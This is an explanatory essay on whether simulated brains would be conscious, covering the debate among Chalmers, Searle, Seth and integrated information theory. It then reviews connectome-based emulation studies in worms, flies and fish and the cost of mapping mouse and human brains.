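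According to the theory, a network needs feedback to be conscious. In a feedforward network, signals pass from one layer to the next and never return, so the network would have no consciousness. A network with the right physical loops would have some, whatever it is made of. Yet if a network with loops runs for ten steps, a feedforward network with ten layers, one for each step, can produce the same output, and the theory would count only the network with loops as conscious.

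The same reasoning applies to a brain simulated on an ordinary computer. In the brain, neurons physically act on one another, with a great deal of feedback. In the computer, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and the same circuits update one set after another. The simulated neurons have feedback in the program, but the theory is about how the physical circuits affect one another. Those circuits are arranged the same way whether the computer is simulating a brain or calculating a payroll. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues use the theory to argue that a computer could do everything a human does without having human experiences.

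The theory does not rule out conscious machines. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in a draft of his book *AI and Consciousness* that it implies some current AI systems are already slightly conscious, and that engineers could design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. They would do this by changing the hardware rather than by simulating a brain more accurately.

The theory is very controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that it implies simple devices that do nothing intelligent could have enormous amounts of consciousness. Observing behaviour can't easily settle the dispute, because under the theory two systems can behave in the same way but differ in consciousness. Anyone who doubts the theory's starting points, or the way its supporters translate them into physics, has little other reason to accept its conclusion about simulated brains.

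### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's 1995 paper contains the best-known argument on the other side. He argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, in fine enough detail, has exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on input. It does not include what the parts are made of.

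The "fading qualia" argument tries to show that a duplicate with the brain's organisation could not lack consciousness. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of your brain has the same organisation but no experiences.
2. Imagine a series of brains between yours and the duplicate. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron and responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons remain.
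3. The organisation stays the same throughout, so every brain in the series produces the same behaviour.
4. Your experience must disappear somewhere along the series, either suddenly or gradually.
5. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules within it, wipes out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series sees only a pale pink where you see bright red, yet sincerely says that the red is bright. This person is conscious and perfectly rational, but wrong about nearly everything they experience.
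7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so experience probably doesn't disappear, and the duplicate is conscious.

Searle suggested a different outcome, in which the patient realises they are going blind and tries to say so, but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons they replaced did. A new belief with no corresponding change in the system would have to be independent of the brain.

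People with a rare condition deny that they are blind, so a person can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while the person in the middle of the series reasons normally.

Even if the argument works, the duplicate might have different experiences, perhaps seeing blue where you see red. The "dancing qualia" argument is meant to exclude this too:

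1. Suppose that the duplicate does see blue where you see red.
2. Divide the series into ten stages, each replacing another tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference.
3. Take the brain at the start of that stage, and install the next set of chips beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch that gives control to one or the other.
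4. Flip the switch back and forth. The person's experience changes each time, perhaps between red and blue.
5. But the organisation is the same in both positions, so the person notices nothing, even while paying full attention.
6. It is extremely implausible that anyone could miss such a change, so the duplicate's experiences are the same as yours.

Chalmers thinks this is the stronger argument, and it also counts against the possibility of a duplicate with no experiences. He adds that molecules in the brain change all the time without affecting its organisation. If such details mattered to experience, our own experiences might be changing constantly without our noticing.

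He presents both arguments as showing what is plausible, not as proofs. He admits that they don't rule out some differences, such as very slight ones in shade or ones that depend on how fast the system runs.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that it would be absurd for a person not to notice their experience changing as their neurons were replaced. If the new circuit sends exactly the same signals to the parts of the brain that monitor experience, those parts cannot detect a difference. Block makes a related objection, which Seth endorses. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, replacing the neurons would change a person's experience, but this could happen without the person being aware of the change. Calling this absurd assumes that the material doesn't matter.

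This objection is serious because it explains how the person could be rational and still be wrong. But it requires that people can miss a change from red to blue while staring at it, which would mean they know much less about their own experience than they think. Performing the operation would not settle the matter, because both sides expect the patient to report that nothing has changed.

### What if no replacement would work?

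Both arguments assume chips that do everything the neurons do. Godfrey-Smith and Cao doubt that such chips are possible. If the chips changed the person's behaviour, there would be no puzzle about experience fading while behaviour stayed the same. Seth adds that we can't learn much about the real world by imagining something that the laws of nature probably rule out.

Chalmers anticipated this. If silicon can't reproduce what neurons do, he says, then no silicon system has the brain's organisation, and his principle doesn't apply to silicon. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he says he is assuming that functional duplicates are possible in order to ask whether they would be conscious. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed conscious systems to be made only of neurons, glia and similar material.

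The argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that if a machine had the brain's organisation, it would be conscious. This is a good answer to someone who accepts that a perfect copy is possible but denies that it would have a mind, though it doesn't address the objection that a perfect copy is impossible.

It also leaves a gap between chips and software, because a brain made of chips has a separate physical part for each neuron and an ordinary computer doesn't. Chalmers tries to close this gap with another series of gradual changes. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. The result is much like Searle's room, or like a processor working through a computer's memory. Chalmers argues that if the causal organisation survives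 every step, so does the experience. Supporters of integrated information theory would say that the physical causal structure has changed along the way, so they can accept that experience fades.

| View | Every neuron replaced by a chip, connected as before | The same brain simulated on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Understands only if the chips have the brain's causal powers | Doesn't understand just because it runs the program |
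| Seth | Probably not conscious, unless it is in some sense alive | Probably not conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Could be conscious, if the physical connections have the right structure | Would not have human experiences |
| Chalmers | Conscious | Conscious |

### Capability and consciousness

Chalmers's argument uses "AI" to mean a machine that can do what people do. In that sense, none of these views about consciousness gives a reason to expect AI later or not at all. Searle accepts that a robot might behave just like a human, and says that we would naturally credit it with a mind until we learned how it worked. Seth says that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is about what a system does. He also suggests that some biological forms of intelligence might be impossible to simulate well enough. That would affect the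 forecast, but it is a claim about what computers can do rather than what they feel.

If "AI" means a mind whose interests matter morally, the answer depends on whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Many philosophers think that any conscious being deserves moral consideration. On Chalmers's view, switching on an emulated brain would create someone with experiences like ours, and running a thousand copies in painful experiments would be a thousand times as bad as running one. On Seth's view, the experiments would probably harm no one. But he admits that he could be wrong and warns that people might not even recognise suffering in a machine, so he argues that nobody should try to create artificial consciousness for its own sake.

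Experts disagree widely. The 2026 draft of *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. No one has a reliable test to show who is right.

Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and still behave normally, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. Seth thinks that machines that convincingly act conscious will seem conscious even to people who are sure the machines aren't, much as two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. He warns that caring about machines that feel nothing would divert concern from people and animals, but that treating them callously might make us callous towards one another.

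Whether an emulation would be conscious is most personal for people who hope to survive by having their brains scanned and emulated, in a process that destroys the original. If consciousness requires living tissue, the emulation would talk about its childhood and its plans but experience nothing. Chalmers believes the emulation would be conscious, but he would still hesitate to undergo the procedure because he isn't sure the person who woke up would be him.

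## How much detail is enough: tests in worms, flies and mice

Researchers need a working brain simulation before they can find out whether one is conscious. They can't yet try to build one of a human brain, but they have simulated the nervous systems of much smaller animals. These models test scale separation by showing how much of what a nervous system does can come from a connectome and simple neurons. Their errors may show what the models are missing.

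A modeller with enough adjustable numbers can make almost any network match a recording or imitate a movement. Predicting the result of an experiment that wasn't used to build the model is a harder test, and passing it is better evidence that the model works the way the animal does.

### Why a digital worm took so long

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. A convincing digital worm took decades longer, which suggests that the wiring diagram alone was not enough to build one.

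One reason is that the map was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 paper, reports that many connections were missing in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerves along the worm's underside. Earlier attempts to complete the diagram had assumed, without good evidence, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others.

Even a complete map of synapses doesn't show how strong each one is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Genes are only a partial guide. For example, one of the worm's sensory neurons has the machinery to inhibit a neighbour through the neurotransmitter glutamate, but it excites that neighbour because it also releases a neuropeptide. In most worm neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, so a modeller has to know how each type of cell responds to input. According to OpenWorm, an open-source project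 to build a digital worm, electrical recordings from individual neurons are crucial for this.

The simulated worm also needs a body, because what a worm senses depends on how it has just moved. A model of the neurons alone can't show whether they would produce normal behaviour. *OpenWorm*, an overview of the project, describes how its members joined a model of the neurons to a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel. OpenWorm's *DD002*, a design document, requires the digital worm's movement to be within 15% of real worms' on five measures, including speed and the frequency of its bends. This is a useful check on behaviour, but a model could pass it even if its neurons' activity differed from that of a real worm's neurons.

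### Testing the worm's wiring

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) carried out the most direct test of the worm's connectome in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. Every neuron in their worms had two genetic additions. A light-sensitive protein system let the researchers switch on a single neuron with a focused laser, a technique called optogenetics. A second protein glowed more brightly when calcium entered the cell, which happens when the neuron is active.

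They held 113 worms still and stimulated a new neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those measured, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. This is a lower limit, because many other pairs gave results too variable to classify either way.

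A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so comparing these responses with a list of direct synapses would be misleading. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression, then stimulated the model's neurons as they had stimulated the real ones. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly in the worm. But the overall match was poor. The researchers measured it with

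R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total variation in the measured responses)

where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the average response for every pair. The model scored below 0.

The wiring might have been right but the assumed strengths and signs wrong, so the researchers had a computer choose the best strength and sign for every known connection, without adding new ones. The match improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling outside the wiring.

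Neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators can reach other neurons by drifting through the fluid between cells. In mutant worms that lack a protein neurons need to release these chemicals, signals followed the wiring more closely than in normal worms, though the match was still not good.

One neuron, RID, shows the effect clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants. Signals within these pairs were about as fast as those within other pairs, and some took less than a second.

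Neuromodulators in the worm can therefore carry fast signals between particular neurons, much as synapses do, as well as slowly adjust the animal's general state. A model that contains only the synapses will miss these fast signals, however accurately it represents each cell's voltage.

This suggests that wiring and simple neurons are not enough, but it does not show that a model needs every molecule. Most of the 53 pairs make matching neuropeptides and receptors, so modellers could add a second network of chemical links based on which genes each neuron uses. The worm would then still have scale separation, but a model of it would need more parts.

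The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic additions made the strain sluggish even when free to move, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and other properties of the neurons, and mistakes in these would make the wiring look less informative than it is. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, because many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection. Randi and colleagues also note that drifting chemicals may suit a very small animal and might act more slowly or weakly in a larger brain.

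*Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compared the large-scale structure of the two maps. Neurons that form a group in the wiring generally do not form the same group in the signalling, although the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, is a separate group in both. Only one pair of neurons is a hub in both maps, hubs being the highly connected neurons that might be expected to have the most influence. Someone who used the wiring to decide which neurons matter most would therefore often choose the wrong ones.

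### Worms with brains and bodies

In later worm models, researchers have tried to add some of what the wiring leaves out. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. Its neurons are compartment models with realistic shapes, and it reproduces the zigzag path that real worms take towards something that attracts them.

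Peking University describes BAAIWorm as simulating all 302 neurons. But *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, as excerpted by Lifeboat, reports a network of 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement. The paper also says that the model began with the right shapes, ion channels and connections, but the network's activity was not realistic until the researchers optimised it.

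So even a compartment model did not produce realistic activity from its measured parts alone. This may be because some measurements were missing or because the model lacked some kinds of signal, and the zigzag path can't show which. A better test is to stimulate the model's neurons one by one, as Randi and colleagues did with real worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does this for a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the model's forward neurons settled at higher activity than its reversal neurons, which fits other evidence that the worm's network is biased towards forward movement.

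### A fly brain made of point neurons

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet a simpler kind of model has done better with it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole central brain, as leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. Each neuron has a voltage v and a second variable g, which represents the input still arriving from recent spikes:

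dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

In the first equation, the voltage moves towards a level set by the input, g, and in the second, the input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises or falls 1.8 ms later by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells. The neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can follow it, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. A neuron usually fires because many spikes arrive close together.

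| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The FlyWire connectome, mapped with an electron microscope |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | A computer's prediction of its neurotransmitter, with each neuron doing only one or the other |
| Resting voltage, threshold and timing | Earlier studies, mostly of flies, with the same values for every neuron |
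| Effect of a single synapse | The one free parameter, set so that strong sugar input made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate |
| Activity without input | Assumed to be zero |
| Cell shape, gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger and other internal states | Left out |

The researchers first tested feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. To check whether this depended on the wiring, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 fired strongly in every simulation with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths.

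The researchers then compared the model with real flies. In one experiment they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

Across all 164 predictions, the model agreed with experiments 91% of the time. Many of these predictions were easy to get right, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. In the experiment with 106 neuron types, always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

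Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding. It also predicted that they could not suppress the response to very strong sugar, whereas bitter taste could. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also did well on a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same brain neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that neuron, though one might expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies matched this prediction. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

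The model's errors also suggest what it is missing. It failed to predict that an inhibitory neuron called Phantom would trigger feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron, which releases the feeding circuit. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent without input, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. The model was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disrupted, in Usnea alone, a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, feeding fell as it did when they silenced the neuron. This suggests that Usnea works through a neuropeptide, and the model doesn't include neuropeptides.

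In flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons, but the model assumes it always inhibits them. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation. To reproduce the right behaviour, modellers therefore need to know what each synapse does as well as how the neurons are wired.

This success doesn't contradict the worm results, because the two studies tested different things. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a response would occur at all, in two circuits that run fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement. They warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and that it will do poorly in circuits with a lot of neuromodulation. The fly results show that wiring and point neurons are enough to predict some reflexes, but don't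 show that they are enough to simulate a whole fly.

### Using a task to fill in missing values

Another fly model lets neurons differ by type and finds the missing values by training. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the brain that detects visual motion. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but neurons of the same type share the same properties, so training has to find only 734 numbers.

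The researchers found these numbers by training the model to work out which way things were moving in video clips, a task they believe the real circuit performs. They used no recordings of the fly's neurons. They trained 50 versions, which gave different results, and compared the activity of the ten that did best at the task with findings from 26 earlier studies.

Earlier experiments had shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light increasing or decreasing. The median response of the ten models was correct for all 32. The models also correctly predicted which neurons are the fly's main motion detectors, and that the neurons feeding into them do not detect motion.

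Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real connectome but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted responses to light and dark fairly well, but not to the direction of motion. Its predictions were poor when it was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect, and also when all excitatory neurons shared one set of properties and all inhibitory neurons another.

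These results suggest that a model can leave out the shape of most of these cells, which are small, but has to allow for differences between cell types. However, the wiring and the task didn't always determine how a model's cells responded. In some trained models, one type of motion detector responded most to upward motion, as the real cell does. In others it responded most to downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, so the two did almost equally well.

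The neuroscientists Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem more generally in 2025. They trained an artificial "student" network to do the same task as a "teacher" network, giving it the teacher's wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. The student often learned the task even though its neurons behaved differently from the teacher's. But when the researchers also trained it to match recordings from a small share of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to match too.

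This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests builders would not have to record from every neuron. But the student was the same kind of network as the teacher, whereas a model of a real brain may leave out entire types of components, such as neuropeptides.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that the number of connections also matters. They ran a similar test with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, knowing which neurons were connected was enough to predict activity well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the copy's activity and the original's. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38 because many more connection strengths were unknown. With rough estimates of those strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. Real brains have sparse connections, which should make them easier to model in this respect.

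### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and claimed "91% behavior accuracy".

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it works. The team connected the two fly models described above to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model and from the brain model back to the body.

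| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| How brain neurons affect one another | The connectome, through the model by Shiu and colleagues |
| Activity of visual neurons | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| How strongly a taste or touch activates sensory neurons | Set by the team |
| Which brain neurons control walking, turning, grooming and feeding | A few neurons that the team chose using earlier experiments |
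| How much those neurons change the fly's movement | Set by the team |
| Leg movements during walking | Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body, and the demonstration uses only a few of them. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The brain model can signal the body to turn left, for example, but it doesn't calculate how to move the six legs.

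The virtual fly does not learn, because its synapses never change strength, and Andregg said it cannot form long-term memories. It also lacks most of the internal states, such as hunger, that change how a real fly responds to the same taste. The company concedes in its technical account that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

Neither post explains the 91% figure. Shiu and colleagues confirmed the same share of their brain model's predictions, and that model had no body. If the figure comes from there, it measures how well the model predicted certain experiments, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

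Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". In an article from The Verge, reproduced by Techyes, the machine-learning professor Aran Nayebi said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, and that its model lacked crucial details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. This is a little unfair, since the model does include predicted neurotransmitters and estimates connection strength from the number of synapses. But nobody measured the strengths directly, and the model leaves out neuromodulators. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the activity that tracks which way a fly's head is pointing.

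Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, partly agreed. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) made the sharpest criticism, using another simulation. It connected the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, and the body walked like a fly.

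The researchers sent randomly mixed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The worm network then ran with fixed connections based on its connectome, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. The researchers trained this artificial network to imitate recordings of real flies, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

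Worms have no legs, so a worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the trained network did all the learning, and that realistic movement is no evidence that the brain model is right. They suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they didn't test this, and one reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm.

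It is less clear how far the criticism applies to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon itself describes mappings set by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the realistic walking is not evidence for the brain model. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, whose group built the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

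The brain model's signals for when to feed or groom have better support, because Shiu and colleagues tested those circuits in real flies and showed that feeding depended on the wiring. But that evidence came before the model had a body.

Newer maps should let researchers replace some of the hand-made parts. The connectome Eon used covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. In October 2025 another group released a connectome of the male fly's entire central nervous system, which includes both. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that also traces how the nervous system connects with the rest of the body. Brunton and colleagues think a realistic virtual fly is achievable, but that researchers still have to identify thousands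 of sensory and motor neurons and match them to the right sensors and muscles.

### Fish, rats and mice

No one has reproduced a vertebrate's behaviour by simulating its whole brain from its wiring. Young zebrafish are promising to start with, because their brains are small and transparent enough for a microscope to record most of the neurons at once. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a public test of how well models can predict the neurons' future activity, based on a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish.

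The first models predicted activity better than simple rules, such as assuming it will stay the same, but they left clear room for improvement. They learned patterns from the recording alone and did not use the fish's wiring, so they don't yet show whether a connectome is enough. Researchers are now mapping the synapses of the same fish. Once they finish, they can check whether adding the wiring improves the predictions, without combining data from different animals.

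The best-known attempt to simulate a mammal's brain in detail was the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched in Switzerland in 2005. It aimed to simulate the rodent brain and eventually the human brain. Its main result, published in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. The model contained about 31,000 neurons, each represented by a compartment model, and about 37 million synapses.

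The team had no connectome of this tissue. They measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of sample neurons, placed copies in a virtual volume, and used rules to decide where synapses would form. The model reproduced several kinds of activity seen in real tissue, and it gave other researchers a large collection of data and software. But it had no body or task, and it did not show that a detailed simulation can see, remember or learn.

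The project ended in 2024 without a simulation of a whole mouse brain that behaved like a mouse. One of the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* calls it a failure and a warning that adding detail does not necessarily bring more understanding. That is a fair verdict on the project's largest aims, but its failure is weaker evidence that detailed simulation can't work, because it never had a complete map of the brain it was trying to copy. Later teams have run much larger simulations on faster supercomputers, but a larger model isn't necessarily more faithful to the brain.

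### What would settle the question

None of these models shows how much detail is enough, partly because each team used a different animal, kind of neuron and measure of success. The fly model with point neurons may have done better than detailed worm models because flies are easier to predict, its data were better or its tests were easier. The "detail-first" strategy that Zanichelli and colleagues propose could distinguish between these explanations if all models of the same animal were given the same tests.

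The models would first have to predict activity that their builders had not used. A team could record an animal's neurons in many situations, fit each model to some of the recordings, and test it on the rest. No model could predict perfectly, because an animal's neurons respond differently each time. Randi and colleagues found that repeating the same stimulation could change the size of the response, and sometimes even its sign. A model should therefore be judged against how well one set of the animal's responses predicts another. The lower limit would be the score of a copy of the network with shuffled wiring, because a model that did no better would have gained nothing from the connectome.

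Circuits that work differently can produce the same ordinary activity, so researchers would also have to activate or silence particular neurons and check whether the model predicts the result. Some analyses of the fly's wiring find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests instead that activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. Both conclusions are drawn from the same connectome, and only experiments that disturb the neurons can show which is right.

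These tests would have to examine the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues that anyone validating the embodied fly should check whether its internal circuits reproduce known biological patterns. The worm-brained fly, for example, would pass a test of walking but fail any test of whether its neurons work like a fly's.

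The last test is learning. Suppose experimenters train a fly to avoid an odour by pairing it with an electric shock. The model should start with the fly's wiring before training, receive the same odours and shocks, and come to avoid the same odour. Its synapses should also change in roughly the same places as the fly's. Eon's fly would fail because its synapses never change. This test matters most for human-level AI, because an emulation would have to learn as people do.

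If the scores stopped improving close to the limit set by the animal's own variability, the level of detail reached by then would be enough for that animal. If they levelled off well below that limit, the model would still be missing something important. The level of detail needed might also differ between species. Drifting neuropeptides could matter more in a worm than in a person, and computation in dendrites could matter more in a large human neuron than in the small cells of a fly's eye.

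## Whether a human brain could be mapped and run on a computer

Experiments on worms, flies and fish may eventually show how much detail a brain model needs. To emulate a human brain, researchers would still need a map of its neurons and synapses, measurements of how those neurons behave, and a computer that could run the model. The computer is the smallest of these problems, because supercomputers have already run networks with as many simple neurons as a human brain. Mapping a whole human brain is far beyond any existing laboratory, though no known physical limit rules it out. Recording most of the neurons in a living person's brain may never be possible.

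### Mapping a brain

Researchers map a brain after death, because the process destroys it. The standard method has five steps:

1. They fill the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, remove it from the skull, and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium so that the cell membranes show up.
2. They cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick, and then into sections of some 30 to 100 nanometres (nm). A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.
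3. They photograph every section with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nm wide, and an ordinary light microscope can't separate objects less than about 250 nm apart.
4. Software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from one section to the next.
5. People proofread the result, looking for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or joined two neurons together.

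Even rare mistakes matter because a single axon can pass through so many sections. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that an axon one millimetre long spans 50,000 pictures if each covers 20 nm of depth. If a section is lost or someone makes an error in tracing an axon, many of a neuron's synapses can be assigned to the wrong cell.

Proofreading has therefore been the main expense. When researchers first traced neurons by hand in images of a whole fly brain, each neuron took about 11 hours. Better software later cut this to 19 minutes of human work. Mouse neurons are larger and more intricate, and correcting just the nearby axon branches of one large cortical cell takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour.

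The table shows how far mapping had got by late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About ten nervous systems, from different worms |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | A whole female brain, and a male's brain and nerve cord |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Pictures of whole brains, with proofreading unfinished |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, about 2% of them proofread |
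| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex with some 16,000 cells, 104 of them proofread at its release |

The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is less than a millionth of the whole.

The cost of fully mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping all the neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and in a human brain $8.6 trillion.

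### Why the estimate for a mouse brain fell

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the money and time needed to produce a complete mouse connectome. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Maximilian Schons led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he argues that a complete map could now be made in about five years for about $100 million, and he gives three reasons.

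The first is expansion microscopy. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, two points 16 nm apart end up about 250 nm apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate them. In 2025 one team used this method on mouse cortex with a standard microscope and made out details about 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth. They also labeled particular proteins, so the same pictures showed which synapses excite, which inhibit, and where the gap junctions are. Electron microscopy reveals much less of this.

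Protein barcodes make neurons easier to trace. A virus carries genes into the neurons, and each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, used 18 such proteins. If each is present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. Software can then match two fragments of one neuron even when they are hundreds of micrometres apart, so a damaged section no longer ruins the trace. In E11 Bio's test, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour.

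Schons's third reason is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research that automates much of the proofreading. It generates many ways of joining the fragments, and a second model checks whether each result has a plausible shape for a neuron. Its developers say people using it can proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

Most of the saving would have to come from proofreading. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion estimate for proofreading by 84 gives $83–250 million. Imaging would still cost $200–300 million by Wellcome's method, so it would also have to become much cheaper for the total to be $100 million.

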